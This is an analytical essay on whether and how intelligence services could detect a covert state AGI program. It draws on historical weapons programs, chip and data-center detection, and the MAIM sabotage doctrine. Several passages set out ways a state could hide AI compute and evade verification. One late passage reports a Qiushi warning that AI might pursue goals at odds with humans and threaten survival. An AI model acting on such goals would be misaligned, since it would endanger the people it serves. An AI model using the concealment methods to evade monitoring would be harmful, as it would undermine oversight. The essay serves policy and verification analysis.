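The order told the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientists and engineers and to list research problems for them to work on. Officials gave no cost estimate at the launch, according to Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025). Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026) reports that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion across 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each. According to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, universities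 lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit groups four. The projects cover subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. The commentary says that Genesis aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years, not to train a bigger chatbot.

Genesis therefore mostly pays scientists to use AI. Its published projects are not an AGI push, but the program could help with one because it brings together the national laboratories' supercomputers and the AI companies.

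A foreign analyst could easily mistake American slogans about superintelligence for signs of a state push for AGI. The White House's official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* declares that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." This sounds like the BJP's promise to induct nuclear weapons, which American analysts should have taken more seriously before India's 1998 tests. But an analyst who applied that lesson here would raise a false alarm. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that Trump is trying to rebrand AI in general with a term that specialists already used for something else. The White House website also applies the term to school lessons and a student competition.

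### *Superintelligence Strategy* and what rivals can see

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. They argue that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others, and that rivals know this and would sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed. Fear of sabotage should then discourage states from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike the nuclear doctrine, which depends on retaliation after an attack, MAIM depends on acting beforehand, with anything from covert interference in a model's training to physical attacks on data centers.

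Sabotaging a rival's AGI project requires better warning than governments had in most of the historical cases. A would-be saboteur has to learn that the project exists, where it is and how close it is to success, all before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the conditions are favorable because the data centers for the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that a state could not easily put them underground, and because security at most AI laboratories is "remarkably lax". But a data center, like the factory buildings at Stepnogorsk, can be easy to find without revealing what goes on inside.

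AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons to expect mistakes:

- Chips and data centers are imperfect measures of progress, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of them.
- Progress may come in bursts, too fast for an intelligence service to follow.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, are doing the work.
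- Spying on a rival's AI looks much like stealing it, so close observation could itself worsen a crisis.

Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but under MAIM a government might respond to a false alarm by sabotaging a foreign data center, which could start a war.

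RAND researchers make a similar objection. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined MAIM soon after the MAIM paper appeared. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recalls their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with something close to paranoia. He adds that neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes greater resilience. Mazarr's plan still calls for as much intelligence on Chinese AI as possible, but it depends less on accurate estimates than MAIM does.

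### Whether there is one decision to detect

Outsiders could in principle have discovered decisions made in the historical programs, such as Stalin's order of August 1945 or Vajpayee's approval of the Indian tests in April 1998. AI has no obvious equivalent to these decisions. According to Arnold, all the major American AI companies have said they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields.

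Hendrycks and Khoja name an activity to watch for, *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. An order to start would be worth detecting, but there may not be one, because a laboratory could reach that point by giving its human researchers a little less to do each month. An outsider would have to know a great deal about the laboratory's working habits to notice.

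Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks it could take days or weeks. In 1949 the United States took more than two weeks to confirm the first Soviet nuclear test. On Abecassis's timetable, a government that took as long might confirm its suspicion only after its rival had built superintelligence.

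The critics may still make too much of gradual progress, because a government could suddenly decide to start a crash program even if the technology improved steadily. Soviet uranium research grew gradually from 1943, until Stalin turned it into a crash program two weeks after Hiroshima. A government could likewise watch companies improve their models for years, then decide in one meeting to take over the best laboratories and concentrate their computers on a single project.

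### Whether the state or companies run the work

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the private sector is playing a leading role at the frontier of AI, so what companies can sell will influence what they build. Spending plans support the claim that companies have a leading role. The South China Morning Post notes that Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion to expand AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers, about ten times the federal commitment to Genesis.

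The Manhattan Project used companies as well. DuPont built and ran the reactors at Hanford, but the Army was its only customer for plutonium and decided what it made. AI companies have many customers besides the government, and their executives decide what to release. Gibbons compares this power with the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, because in both cases one person's choice can affect millions. An intelligence service that watched only ministers and generals could miss the executives whose decisions matter most.

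China may be different. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller calls China's AI industry more centrally controlled than America's. Arnold writes that leading Chinese firms have close ties to the government and must assist it on request. Mueller also suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control an AGI built by an American company.

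Private ownership of AI labs and data centers is weaker evidence against a secret state program than it first appears. Stalin had to build a nuclear industry before he could have a bomb, and foreign intelligence services could detect the construction. But a government that wanted AGI could use a company's existing staff and data centers, perhaps under an ordinary-looking contract.

### Whether there is a recognizable finish line

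A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts this with AI, whose strategic value is "continuous, not binary" and depends on how well it performs. The essay also argues that AI is useful in almost every industry and has no equivalent of enriched uranium that a few governments could withhold. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon rather than a sprint to a finish line, and argues that countries win it by spreading AI through their economies.

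The disagreement over definitions supports these critics. The 2024 commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also write in the RAND collection, require only that a system can do most economically valuable work. Mueller's definition includes a system's ability to improve itself without human help. Three analysts, each using a different one of these definitions, could study the same system and disagree about whether its owner had AGI.

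This creates a practical problem for MAIM. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear red line, the launch of an attack, which the other side can see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without precise limits. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although no one knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But a potential attacker in that example is unsure only about how the Americans would react. With AI, the state making the threat would also have to guess what its rival was doing.

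The nuclear finish line was also less clear than it seems, since the first Soviet test did not mean that the Soviets had a usable stockpile. The AI critics allow for an exception. The AI Frontiers essay on nonproliferation concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold would change his argument.

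Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as who is right. According to Mazarr's summary, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely is as important as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to follow quickly and copy American advances, in which case it would put its effort into espionage. But these are American accounts, and a government planning a secret AGI push would have good reason to encourage them.

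### Whether the work is secret

Much of the work is public. Companies sell access to their models, and Arnold notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly let anyone download theirs. Foreign intelligence services already know that the United States and China are developing advanced AI, whereas Soviet intelligence had to discover the British bomb project in 1941. Foreign services might still miss a better model that a company has not released, or a separate military project.

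Openness in one part of an industry does little to expose a hidden part. Vaynman and Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are "virtually indistinguishable", so a state can easily present military development as civilian. Inspectors would need so much access to check that they might also learn the host's commercial and military secrets. The critics are right that AI is commercial and general-purpose, and this is a good argument against copying nuclear treaties. But these traits would make a secret program harder to find, and they do not make one less likely.

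A threat of sabotage also gives states more to hide. Arnold expects that a country might spread false information to make its AI look less advanced than it is. Even Mazarr, who opposes MAIM, recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that nobody can destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that alarm others. If a rival did so anyway and refused to negotiate, they would take this as "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. This rule is risky because a country that followed Mazarr's advice purely for protection would look much like one racing for dominance. The CIA took a similar risk in 2002 when it attributed missing evidence of an Iraqi nuclear program partly to concealment.

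### Which historical case each view brings to mind

The Manhattan Project is a useful comparison if a government gathers researchers and computers into one large AGI project. Outside specialists may notice such an effort, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the Manhattan Project. The comparison is weaker on timing, because the Manhattan Project had to build its factories before it could make a bomb, while much of what an AGI project needs already exists.

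If progress is gradual and companies do most of the work, India's nuclear program is a more useful comparison. A foreign service could follow a rival's general ability from its published models, as the Americans followed India's nuclear ability, but be unable to tell whether the rival's leaders had decided to seize the laboratories or let AI systems take over the research. And if a country is always building data centers for ordinary customers, analysts may stop noticing new ones, as American analysts got used to activity at India's Pokhran test site.

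Biopreparat is the precedent for Vaynman and Volpe's concern about military work inside a civilian industry. An AI program could have even better cover than Biopreparat, which did little civilian work. Most of the work at a commercial AI company would really be civilian, and the secret work could run on the same machines.

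## Which of the historical signs would reveal an AGI push

A foreign intelligence service looking for an AGI push would start with the same kinds of signs that gave away older secret weapons programs. Most would be weaker evidence now, because ordinary AI companies produce them all the time.

| Sign | What it might look like in an AGI push | How often it occurs innocently | How a state could hide it |
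|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | Leading laboratories stop publishing or releasing models | Very often | Keep releasing older work |
| People | Researchers disappear from view or may not travel | Often | Leave them in their old jobs |
| Purchases | Huge orders of AI chips | Very often | Order through ordinary companies |
| Sites | New data centers with heavy cooling | Often | Use existing data centers |
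| Physical traces | Nothing like fallout; perhaps a feat beyond any public model | Seldom | Keep the feat secret |
| Human sources | An insider describes the project | Seldom, though some sources lie | Tell very few people |
| Declared intentions | Leaders promise to build AGI first | Very often | Talk about other goals |

### Silent laboratories and missing researchers

Georgy Flerov could learn something from silence in 1942 because physicists normally published their important results, but AI companies often don't publish theirs. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic did this without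 needing a government request, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

Suppose 90 percent of laboratories in a state push would keep their main results secret, and 70 percent of other leading laboratories also do. A laboratory's secrecy would then raise the estimated probability that it is part of a state push from 5 percent to only about 6 percent.

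A sudden change in behavior would be better evidence, especially if competitors made it at the same time. If one Chinese company stopped releasing its models, it might just have found a way to make money from them. If five rivals stopped in the same month, a government order would be a more likely explanation, though the government might only want to keep the models away from foreign armies.

Outsiders could learn more from a laboratory's silence if it had routinely disclosed more beforehand. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. If Anthropic kept publishing such figures and then stopped without explanation, outsiders would have a baseline to compare the silence against, as Flerov did. They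 have much less of a baseline for most other laboratories.

The disappearance of AI researchers from public view could also be a sign. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that at most tens of thousands of people, and possibly only thousands, matter to the most advanced AI work. An intelligence service could track many of them by name. But AI researchers often change employers or start companies, and some stop publishing when they do, so a service would have to look for many departures to the same place or to no known place.

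Travel bans are similarly ambiguous. The KGB let only a handful of Biopreparat's scientists go abroad, but a government today might keep its AI researchers at home because it feared that foreign companies would hire them or foreign spies would question them. A ban would show only that the state considered their knowledge valuable, as most governments already do. If a state took over a company's laboratory and left the staff in place, no researchers would go missing.

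### Data centers and chips

Much of the recent work on finding hidden AI projects is about verifying treaties that would limit AI. Treaty inspectors could expect some cooperation from the host country that a spy agency could not. But satellites can observe a country without its permission, so the research on satellite detection applies to both.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find a data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts. Its chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but they would need cooling equipment that is very unusual on a building that small. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

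Smaller sites are much harder to recognize. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody outside them can say by how much.

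Concealment would also make a push harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025) calculate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce this much, so a state might not need to connect such a site to the public grid.

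Finding a large data center is only a first step in detecting an AGI push. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and cryptocurrency miners run many sites that use similar amounts of power.

Purchase records look more promising at first. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings for only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace most of the rest but that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that data centers also need many specialized components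 besides chips, so the records of the companies that make them might also reveal a hidden site.

But a chip order is a much weaker sign than the calcium from Bitterfeld, because chips have many ordinary buyers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) finds that the companies that build the leading models don't have most of the world's AI computing power. A foreign analyst who warned of an AGI push whenever someone bought 50,000 chips would be wrong nearly every time.

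### Whether counting chips repeats the uranium error

An analyst who dates a rival's progress by counting its chips might repeat the mistake that American analysts made about Soviet uranium ore.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some reason to worry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Outsiders had typically guessed too high. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model with the same computing or less.

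A rough calculation shows what this means for a hidden site. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. Ten thousand chips would then manage 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and

10^26 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

A site with 100,000 chips would need about 29 days. So a site of about the smallest size that satellites can reliably find could train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models in under a year, and a larger, carefully concealed site could do it in a month. The builders would also need Anthropic's methods, or equally good ones.

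Some proposed treaties look outdated by the same measure. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Two of these set the limit at 10^27 and would require a license starting at 10^25. Most of the new Claude models needed at most a tenth of the 10^27 limit, so an intelligence service that looked only for training runs above it would miss most of those models.

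backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the figure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. The post mentions Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly monitor almost all AI chips. Its authors, the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, they calculate that a country which hid the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to turn it into a decisive advantage. Of today's chips, 1.5 percent is about 300,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in ten days. Someone replying to backslashN concluded that covert projects must be easier than the authors of Plan A had assumed.

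That may be so, but in another reply Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and not necessarily the largest. If one of the largest took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, as he supposes for illustration, the site with 10,000 chips would need well over two years to match it. Researchers also need computing power before the final training run, for experiments to find out which ideas work. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

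Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research depends on computing power. In it,

software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labor here includes work by AI systems. If a rival had equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power, it would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of the leader's speed. With a hundredth, it would progress at about 13 percent. It would probably be slower in practice, because AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage would reduce labor too. The exponents are rough guesses, but with any similar values a chip shortage would slow research without stopping it.

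Small experiments can also mislead. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No intelligence service could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some are useful only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that saves 10 percent in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. A project with few chips might never discover such a method, though it could still copy it.

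Better data can also make up for a shortage of chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and training text from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than a commercial training run, so the proportions might differ at full scale. But an analyst who counts only chips will miss both improvements.

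Chips limit how many copies of a model a state can run and how many experiments it can try, but surprisingly few may be enough to train one very capable model. Chip counts, like estimates of uranium ore, are therefore a reasonable way to judge the size of a rival's program but a poor way to judge how soon it could succeed.

### Copied models

Stolen designs helped Soviet engineers build their bomb sooner, but the engineers still had to make the plutonium. A state that stole a trained AI model, which is a computer file, would need chips to run it but could skip the training. A state could also pay for access to a rival's model and train its own on the answers, a method called *distillation*. This usually gives an imperfect copy, but it is cheap, and the rival would find it hard to tell a spy from any other customer.

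If someone stole the best American model, a rival could have an equally good one the next day, however few chips it had used for research. Analysts who ignored theft in their estimates would therefore repeat an error the CIA made about the Soviet bomb.

The best place to look for this sign, the theft of a model, is inside the laboratory that might lose it. Its security staff could notice a huge transfer of data long before a foreign service noticed a rival's improvement. Plan A proposes limiting the most secure data centers' connections so severely that copying a model over the network would take decades, and searching visitors for storage devices. A sudden improvement in a rival's models could result from theft, but the rival might also have made the same discovery independently.

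### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In 1949, the Americans learned from fallout that a Soviet bomb had exploded and what it was made of. Finishing a powerful AI model leaves no such trace. Training uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does running existing models for customers. Outsiders would probably have to infer the new model's existence from how its owners used it.

There was a chance to look for such signs at the end of 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly, and their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, dated the discoveries only to "recent months". During that time they had models that any intelligence service would have wanted, and the public did not know.

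Rumors were circulating by 30 November, but they were not much help. Drudge Retort's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reproduces a post from that day in which WIRED played down "doomsday rumors". The magazine wrote that Anthropic's forthcoming research seemed to affect systems that could be used for post-quantum cryptography, the newer kind designed to resist quantum computers, and not the encryption in wide use. The companies later said that the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's papers on that subject, so anyone who thought the rumors came from those papers would have worried about the wrong systems.

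On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's secret communications, urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the public evidence the next day. The NSA wrote that "Frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods of encryption. Eight large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, appealed late at night for everyone to switch. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real.

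By 3 December, a careful foreign analyst could have worked out most of the story. American AI companies had found a weakness in encryption in use, probably in RSA or elliptic curves, and two governments believed them. The analyst could also have guessed that AI had done much of the work, since Prince suggested calling the new standards "post-AI". But the analyst could not have known which of the companies had made the discovery, or that two had made it separately. Above all, the analyst could not have known that the models were unreleased, because good mathematicians using a public model might have found the same weakness.

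It was also hard to judge how serious the danger was. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials saw no immediate threat. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), the NSA described "a significant threat" in its notice, but found no immediate and widespread threat in a statement issued the same day with two other federal bodies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

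Outsiders learned all this because the companies and the government had decided to warn people. A state that wanted to read its rivals' messages would have kept quiet. It might still have revealed its ability by hurrying to replace the encryption on its own networks, but that could also have an innocent explanation, since the NSA had already set a deadline of 1 January for part of the change because of quantum computers. The episode is therefore better evidence of how long a dangerous ability can stay hidden than of how outsiders might detect one.

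A government may also be able to anticipate such an ability by looking at what its own companies' unreleased models can do. Two companies working separately had reached a similar point at about the same time, and they warned in their statement that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research. Those models are therefore a rough guide to what a close rival's models might soon do. This is a kind of mirror-imaging, and it would fail if the rival had taken a different route, but it would at least give some notice before the rival used the ability.

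### What public models leave out

The CIA could not test Soviet uranium, but analysts can test any model that a rival releases. They can also compare benchmark scores to estimate how many months the rival's best public models trail their own country's.

Such an estimate covers only the models each side has chosen to release. If American companies kept their best models private for six months and a Chinese laboratory kept its best model private for nine, a public lag of three months would mean the two sides were level. If both waited equally long, the Chinese laboratory really would be three months behind, and if it waited less than the American companies, it would be further behind than it looked. Nobody outside knows how long either side waits, and the delay may differ from one model to the next.

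A public model shows the minimum its makers can do. If a Chinese company releases a model that can do a week of a programmer's work, analysts know that at least one Chinese laboratory had that ability by then, but not what else the laboratory has. A government that wanted to appear harmless could let its companies keep releasing good but outdated models.

### Insiders

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than earlier secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs that take up much physical space. The first method he lists for finding covert projects is encouraging insiders to talk. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying this for secret AI projects and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.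 He assumes a treaty has banned such projects. Without a treaty, insiders might see the work as legal and even patriotic, so fewer would come forward.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, also argues that human sources will become more important, because AI will make other kinds of intelligence easy to get and flood analysts with noise and disinformation. An intelligence journal is likely to favor this conclusion, but the cases of the MAUD report and Biopreparat support it. The article adds that AI may undermine the security of electronic communications. If so, the first state to break its rival's encryption might learn about the rival's AI program from intercepted messages.

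Foreign intelligence services could end up with very few potential human sources on an AGI push. The Manhattan Project and the Soviet germ program needed huge workforces, while a push inside one AI company might involve a few thousand people. As AI systems take over more of the research, even fewer people would need to know. The project would still produce code, experiment records and electricity bills, and a foreign service might steal some of them.

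Specialists could check an AI insider's story far better than American analysts could check Curveball's. If the insider brought a copy of a secret model, specialists could run it themselves, and even a few of its answers to hard problems might show whether it was better than any public model. These tests would not show whether the state was behind the project.

### Stated intentions

In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy.

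The *Qiushi* essay is a weaker sign of intent than the BJP's statements before the Indian tests of 1998, because the BJP had promised to do something and the essay only describes a danger. It does not call for slowing down. A leader who believed it might seek an agreement with Washington, or might decide that such dangerous work belonged under state control and begin the kind of project that foreign services fear. The essay is decent evidence that some people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but little evidence of what they will do.

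Chinese companies have been more explicit. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". These statements are closer to the BJP's promise, but they come from businesses that also want to impress investors and customers. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. An analyst could therefore cite a Chinese source for almost any view of China's intentions.

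The BJP's promise was credible in 1998 mainly because Vajpayee had already ordered tests once, in 1996. For AI, the equivalent would be a major step a government had already taken, such as taking control of several companies' computers or putting a senior official in charge of their research. Negotiations could also provide evidence. On 20 November President Trump announced that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of their meeting gives few details. If the two governments start discussing inspections, analysts should pay close attention to which ones each refuses. A government with a secret project would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out of particular data centers, but a government that only feared the theft of its companies' models might refuse the same visits.
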